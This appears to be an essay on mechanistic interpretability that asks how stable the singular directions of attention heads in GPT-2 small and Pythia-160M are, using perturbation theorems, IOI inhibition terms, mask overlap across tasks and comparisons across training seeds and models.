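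These are poor results for VPD, but the people who ran the test had designed the rival method. They also trained VPD on single matrices inside deep models, while its developers decomposed all the matrices of a shallow model together. VPD has five losses to balance, so other people may not get the best results from it. On their own model, the developers found that its subcomponents scored about as well on such a test as the features of comparable activation-based methods, provided they ignored causal importances below 0.1. Probably nobody has yet made VPD work on a large model.

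The outside test doesn't apply to the three attention cases because it includes no query or key matrix. The rival method also splits the combined matrices of a layer, but its results for IOI still fit the familiar heads quite well. In inhibition head 8.6 of GPT-2 small, deleting one query component and one key component from the weights strongly suppressed the head's attention to the repeated name. In induction head 5.5, removing a query component for names and a key component for tokens that follow names suppressed the induction pattern. In that head, however, the method found only the general "follows a name", not the more specific "follows John" that the head needs to find the right position.

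## How stable are the directions across prompts, tasks and models?

A singular direction can be stable in one sense and unstable in another, so each sense needs separate evidence. The weights may determine the direction so loosely that a tiny change to the matrix produces a different one. Even a precisely determined direction may respond to different things on different prompts. If its role is the same on every prompt, two tasks may still rely on different sets of directions. And a direction that works reliably in GPT-2 small may have no counterpart in another model, or in a second GPT-2 small trained from a different random initialization.

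### A change of 0.1 and a turn of 32 degrees

Take an OV matrix with just two terms, of strengths 3 and 2.9, whose read and write directions lie along the two axes. Suppose that a little more training adds 0.1 in the corners:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 3 & 0.1 \\ 0.1 & 2.9 \end{pmatrix}$$

Because this matrix is symmetric, its directions turn by an angle $\theta$ with $\tan 2\theta = 2 \times 0.1/(3-2.9) = 2$, so $\theta$ is about 32 degrees. If the first axis stood for names and the second for places, the leading direction would change from pure names, $(1, 0)$, to a mixture, $(0.85, 0.53)$. Yet the head still behaves almost as before, because its output for any input of length one moves by only 0.1. If 2.9 were replaced by 1, the same change would turn the directions by only about 3 degrees.

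In two dimensions, the plane that the two directions span is the whole space, so it can't move. With a third axis of strength 1, the plane of the first two axes can move, but it doesn't if the 0.1 mixes only those two. If the 0.1 links the first axis to the third instead, the plane tilts by about 3 degrees. Patching the two leading terms together would therefore give almost the same result before and after either change, but patching the leading term alone might not.

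Principal angles make this comparison precise for subspaces of any dimension. *A useful variant of the Davis–Kahan theorem for statisticians* (Yu, Wang and Samworth, 2014) gives the standard definition. If the columns of $V$ and $V'$ form orthonormal bases for the two subspaces, the singular values of $V^\top V'$ are the cosines of the principal angles. When $V'$ is $V$ rotated by 32 degrees within its own plane, $V^\top V'$ is a rotation matrix, so both singular values are 1 and both angles are zero. The planes spanned by $e_1, e_2$ and by $e_1, e_3$ share the direction $e_1$, while $e_2$ and $e_3$ are perpendicular, so the angles are 0 and 90 degrees.

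Wedin's theorem, from 1972, limits how far a subspace can turn. Let $E$ be the change to the matrix and $\lVert E \rVert$ the most by which it can move the output for an input of length one. Write $\sigma_k$ for the singular values before the change and $\sigma'_k$ for those after it. In the form that *Rate-Optimal Perturbation Bounds for Singular Subspaces with Applications to High-Dimensional Statistics* (2016) uses, slightly simplified, the largest principal angle between the spans of the first $r$ directions before and after satisfies

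$$\sin \theta_{\max} \le \frac{\lVert E \rVert}{\sigma'_r - \sigma_{r+1}}$$

as long as the denominator is positive. In words, the sine of the turn is at most the size of the change divided by the gap between the weakest direction inside the subspace and the strongest one outside it. The limit covers the read side and the write side. For the leading direction in the example it allows 38 degrees, against an actual turn of 32, and with 1 in place of 2.9 it allows about 3. Gaps between directions inside the subspace don't enter the formula, so a plane can be well determined even if its two directions have equal strengths.

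*Spectral Methods for Data Science* (2020) gives a version that uses the original matrix's gap and applies only if the change is smaller than that gap. For a single direction in the middle of the spectrum, the gaps on both sides matter, as Yu and colleagues make explicit in their variant.

### Which directions of a real head are well determined?

Most QK matrices in GPT-2 small have nearly flat spectra, with the strongest of the 64 terms only about twice as strong as the weakest. If we scale the strongest term to 1, the 63 gaps between consecutive terms add up to about 0.5, so the average gap is about 0.008. A change to the matrix of size 0.01, or 1% of the strongest term, is larger than that, so Wedin's theorem guarantees nothing about a typical single direction.

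The span of all 64 directions is much more stable. The next singular value is zero, which leaves a gap of about 0.5, so the same change can tilt the span by at most slightly more than one degree.

But Wedin's theorem describes the worst case. *Analysis of singular subspaces under random perturbations* (2024) points out that for random noise, the theorem's limit on rotation becomes loose or even uninformative when the gap is small. Suppose the 1% change consists of independent random numbers in all 768 by 768 entries. Its size $\lVert E \rVert$ is about 55 times a typical entry, while the mixing of two directions depends on numbers about as large as one entry. Two neighboring directions separated by the average gap would rotate into each other by only about a degree. So random noise does little harm except to directions with nearly equal strengths. Patterned changes, such as further training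 or a different way of folding in the normalization weights, are the greater danger.

A reader of Millidge and Black's work on token lists raised the problem of close singular values. If two values are equal, rotating their two read directions and their two write directions by the same angle gives an equally valid SVD. The plot of one OV matrix seemed to show nearly all values at either about 10 or about 0, which would make the individual directions almost arbitrary. The reply was that the plot was misleading because the sudden drop after the 64th value dominated its scale. Replotted without the zeros, the values fall roughly exponentially to about 0.6, with none very close to its neighbor.

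That is a fair answer for the strong directions. If the values start near 10, each is about 4–5% larger than the next, so the first gap is about 0.4 and the last about 0.03. A change of size 0.1 would turn the first direction by less than 20 degrees, but it is larger than the gaps between the smallest values, so the weakest directions could mix freely with one another.

TransformerLens is a popular software library for studying language models. Its manual page for one tool, *transformer_lens.SVDInterpreter*, warns that numerical instability makes the results inconsistent across devices, and that the library's default settings don't reproduce Millidge and Black's results very well. Rounding errors seem too small to explain much of the inconsistency by mixing directions. Ordinary 32-bit arithmetic keeps about seven significant digits, so it should turn a direction noticeably only if two singular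 values agree to several digits. Flipped signs are a more likely cause, because they swap the top and bottom of a token list. The default settings probably matter because they fold the normalization into the weights.

Some published labels are more exposed to this problem than others. The inhibition terms 8.10.1 and 8.6.2 are among the strongest in their heads. The two terms of the duplicate channel, 3.0.1 and 3.0.2, are next to each other in strength, so they could easily mix. Ahmad and colleagues label $S_{28}$ in head 9.6 and $S_{51}$ in head 9.9, which are both deep in the spectrum. A quick check would be to add a random 1% change to each head's matrix a hundred times, recompute the SVD and report how far each labeled direction turns. If a direction turns a lot but the subspace it spans with its neighbors barely moves, the label should apply to that subspace rather than to the single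 direction.

### The same direction on a new prompt

The directions of a given matrix are the same for every prompt. The prompt determines the readings along them, and therefore how important each term is. Ahmad and colleagues emphasize this, describing the projection of a write direction onto the vocabulary as a constant that depends only on the learned weights and is scaled by one number per prompt.

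Any matrix has this constancy, even a random one, so it can't be evidence that a direction has a meaning. That evidence has to come from the readings. A direction keeps its role if a description written from one set of prompts predicts its readings on another, and if changing those readings has the same kind of effect on both. It also helps if the new prompts separate explanations that the old ones confounded, as the relabeled answer options did for Chinchilla.

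By that standard, the inhibition terms do well. They steer head 9.9 between two names and also through lists of household objects, which are worded differently and mention no people. "First or second name" is therefore too narrow a description of their role. The singular terms of Llama's filter heads worked almost as well on prompts unlike those used to choose them.

Some evidence also comes from ordinary text. Merullo and colleagues ran GPT-2 small on OpenWebText-10K, a sample of web pages, and looked at examples in which the four inhibition heads attended strongly to some token. The heads were mainly active in lists and other places where the model should avoid repeating itself. After "serotonin, dopamine, and", for example, they attend to the substances already named. This fits both IOI and the object lists, in which the model has to produce something it hasn't just used.

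However, the examples show where whole heads attend, while the inhibition terms describe what the heads write. Head 8.6 could attend to earlier list items on web pages while term 8.6.2 stayed near zero and the head's other 63 terms produced its output. The attention patterns also aren't very distinctive. Heads 6.1, 6.7 and 8.3 had qualitatively similar patterns, though they were less selective for earlier list items, and 8.3 doesn't act as an inhibition head in IOI. A better test would record the readings of 8.6.2 and 8.10.1 on every token of such text. If the terms work as pointers, a reading's sign and size should predict which earlier item the name movers avoid.

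### The two directions of head 9.6

Ahmad and colleagues go further and claim that some directions are "universal", with the same function across tasks. Their examples are two QK directions of name mover head 9.6. $S_1$ detects the first token "regardless of the task context", and $S_7$ separates names and objects from actions. They illustrate each direction with attention scores from one prompt.

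The claim is very likely true for $S_1$. In GPT-2 a token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so the residual stream at the first position depends only on the first token, and its key is the same in every prompt that begins with that token. The query could still change the score, but a direction that separates the first token so sharply on IOI prompts probably does so elsewhere too. This stability is therefore not evidence about what 9.6 does for a particular task.

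The claim about $S_7$ would be more interesting if true, but one prompt is far too little evidence for it. In IOI prompts, the names fill a few fixed slots and the verbs come from a short list, so the direction might respond to past-tense verbs, or to whatever usually follows a name. The two other tasks hardly help, because Greater-Than prompts mention no people and the pronoun prompts contain no action. Words that can be either a name or a verb, such as "Mark", "Grace" and "Will", would make a much better test. If $S_7$ gives a high score to "Grace" as a person's name and a low one to "grace" in "flowers grace the table", that would confirm a new prediction based on the label.

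The numbering can also be misleading, because a direction's number is only its rank within its own head. In head 9.9, $S_7$ is a first-token direction.

### Do two tasks select the same directions?

A direction could keep its meaning everywhere and still matter for only one task. To measure how much two tasks share, we can train masks for each and count the directions that both keep. Ahmad and colleagues trained separate masks for IOI, Greater-Than and pronouns but don't report the overlap. The mask values they give in detail come from different heads for different tasks, so we can't work out the overlap from those values either. They acknowledge that the method's results are "highly dependent on the used dataset", and that the dataset may not reveal every direction in the model.

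The IOI masks were trained on 1,000 prompts and tested on another 1,000, so the selection evidently carries over to new names and objects, though it may not carry over to new sentence patterns. Nobody seems to have published how much the selected singular directions overlap across templates, paraphrases or tasks.

Work on whole heads suggests that the overlap may be low. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) selects the heads that mediate the effect of evidence in a prompt, then repeats the selection with the evidence in different orders. Its model has more layers than GPT-2 small, so the head numbers don't correspond.

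| Order of the evidence | Heads selected | Includes head 10.2? |
|---|---|---|
| Front | 1 | yes |
| Interleaved | 3 | yes |
| Back | 12 | no |

Each of these sets was identical across five random seeds, but a reproducible set can still apply to only one arrangement of the prompt. The "front" and "back" sets have no head in common, and "back" and "interleaved" share 2 of the 13 heads that appear in either. With randomly shuffled evidence, three selections overlapped more, sharing between 5 of 9 and 6 of 7 heads.

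*Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) gives Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct the same tasks, such as naming a country's capital or giving an antonym, once with examples and once with an instruction. It then measures what share of the heads that retrieve the correct answer is common to both. Only the prompt style changes, so a low overlap can't be due to a difference in task. The same comparison would be useful for singular directions because it would separate the effect of wording from the effect of the task.

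Two random sets as large as the IOI and Greater-Than selections would share about 154 directions. Even an overlap of several hundred would be weak evidence that the tasks reuse directions, because two tasks that use the same heads could share that many by chance. A stricter baseline shuffles each task's selected directions within each matrix. If two tasks each keep 20 of the 64 QK directions in some head, they would share about 6 by chance, so sharing 15 would be strong evidence that they reuse directions as well as heads, but sharing 7 would not.

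A single random draw of attention heads isn't enough for a reliable control. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) compares selected heads with random ones on an induction test. In Pythia 1B, the original random draw gave 36.05%, against a baseline of 4.05%. Eight further draws averaged 8.02% and ranged from 0.65% to 28.30%. In OLMo 1B, a model of about the same size, the random draws stayed close to the baseline. The paper recommends at least five draws whenever the effect of a random control is large or has an unexpected sign.

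The overlap between two training runs on the same task from different starting values also gives a useful upper limit. This overlap is probably well below 100%, given duplicates like those in head 9.1.

Because of duplicates, a low overlap count could also hide real agreement. Principal angles don't help, because all the directions come from one set of perpendicular vectors. The angles between two selections are therefore always 0 or 90 degrees, and computing them just counts the overlap again. A better test is to swap the masks. We could train masks on ten of Wang and colleagues' fifteen IOI templates, run the masked model on the other five, and compare its KL divergence with the KL divergence from masks trained on those five and from masks shuffled within each matrix. We could test masks from another task the same way. If the swapped masks do nearly as well as those trained on the test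 templates, the selection is stable in the sense that matters, even if the two masks keep different directions.

### When the model is trained again

Whole heads are again the best-studied case. Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, trained 26 model designs from scratch, with 50 random starts for each design with two to eight layers and five for each GPT-2 small design. They ran pairs of models on the same prompts and flattened each head's attention weights into a vector. They matched each head to the one with the most similar vector in the same layer of the other model, then averaged those similarities over all the other models.

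In a model with eight layers of eight heads, the average cosine similarity was close to 1.0 in the first layer and about 0.70 in the fifth. The drop in the middle layers was larger in models with more layers and with longer prompts. In models with 8 and 12 layers, the least stable layer was roughly 40–80% of the way through. GPT-2 small's inhibition heads are within that range, in the eighth and ninth of its twelve layers. Training with AdamW, which shrinks the weights slightly at every step, made the heads of the deeper models considerably more alike across runs and hardly changed how well the models predict text.

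Heads in GPT-2 put much of their attention on the first token by default, which makes any two patterns look alike. A similarity of 0.70 therefore doesn't mean that 70% of a head's function recurs. Bali and colleagues also find that heads in the early and late layers resemble others in their own layer, while heads in the middle layers are more distinctive. A head with near-copies in its layer is easy to match in another model, so part of the dip in the middle layers may come from how much the heads within a layer differ. Subtracting a head's similarity to an average head in the other model's layer would help.

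They also report that the residual stream is much more stable across runs than the heads are. They measured the two with different tools, so the amounts of stability aren't comparable, but a more stable stream is plausible. Two trained models could hold the same information in the stream but divide the writing of it differently among their heads. A subspace of the stream might then recur across models even if no singular direction of any one head does.

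The functions of attention heads seem to recur more reliably than their locations. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) tracked attention to the previous token in Pythia models with different random seeds. This attention pattern tended to appear between training steps 512 and 2,000, but the layers and heads where it formed varied considerably between seeds, and even more between models.

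### The inhibition term in Pythia-160M

Merullo and colleagues report the closest thing to a replication of a single direction, in Pythia-160M. In that model, inhibition head 6.6 feeds name mover 9.5 mainly through the term 6.6.2. As in GPT-2 small, the sign of the term's reading depends on which name the model should avoid. The recurrence is not trivial, because Pythia-160M comes from a different developer and uses rotary position embeddings.

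The surrounding circuit differs, though. GPT-2 small has four inhibition heads, which get their signal partly from duplicate-token heads. In Pythia, the term 6.6.2 composes strongly with induction head 4.11. Head 4.11 in GPT-2 small is the previous-token head, so head numbers, like direction numbers, don't carry over between models. Both models have a one-dimensional signal with the same function, but nobody has shown that they share anything more. The object-list experiments have no published counterpart in Pythia.

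Pythia also has 144 training checkpoints. Merullo and colleagues took the final version of 6.6.2 and measured, at each checkpoint, how often two prompts that differ only in the order of the names fell on opposite sides of it. A low value early in training could mean that the model did not yet represent the order, or that it represented the order along another direction. The steering result is more informative because adding the final term strengthened inhibition at earlier checkpoints, so the heads that read the signal must already have responded to roughly the final direction.

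An SVD at every checkpoint would show how far the term itself moves. The residual stream keeps its coordinates from one checkpoint to the next, so angles between old and new directions are meaningful. The comparison has to match terms by angle rather than by position in the list, because two terms swap positions whenever their singular values cross. Their directions can also mix at the crossing, and then only the angle between the planes they span before and after is worth reporting.

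### Comparing directions between two models

We can't directly compare directions from separately trained models. Once we fold the normalization weights into the matrices, we can rotate a model's entire residual stream, and every matrix to match, without changing its behavior. Two training runs could therefore learn the same circuit in different coordinates, and their matching directions would be no more alike than random ones, with a cosine similarity of about 0.03.

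A fair test has to find the rotation first. Run both models on the same varied text, and collect their residual streams at some layer, with the average subtracted, as the rows of $X$ and $X'$. The rotation $Q$ that brings $XQ$ closest to $X'$ comes from yet another SVD:

$$X^\top X' = A\,\Sigma\,B^\top \quad\Longrightarrow\quad Q = A B^\top$$

(Reflections count as rotations here.) We can then use $Q$ to map a head's directions into the other model and compute their principal angles to the directions of the best-matching head there. The text used to fit $Q$ should contain no IOI prompts, or the fit could create the agreement we are testing for. GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M both have 768 dimensions but split text into tokens differently, so we would have to align their residual streams at the ends of words.

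Existing models could be used to test whether the directions are stable across random seeds. Bali and colleagues mention an earlier set of GPT-style models with five seeds at each of several sizes, and Pythia variants with nine. No published work seems to have used principal angles to compare the singular directions of attention heads across seeds in such a set.

Here too, random subspaces overlap more than one might expect. Two random 64-dimensional subspaces of a 768-dimensional stream contain directions, one from each, that are only about 56 degrees apart (a cosine similarity of 0.55). A smallest principal angle of 50 degrees between the full write spaces of two models' inhibition heads would therefore be only slightly smaller than expected by chance. For single terms such as 8.6.2 and 6.6.2, the angle expected by chance is close to 90 degrees, so a 50-degree angle would be strong evidence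 of a shared direction.
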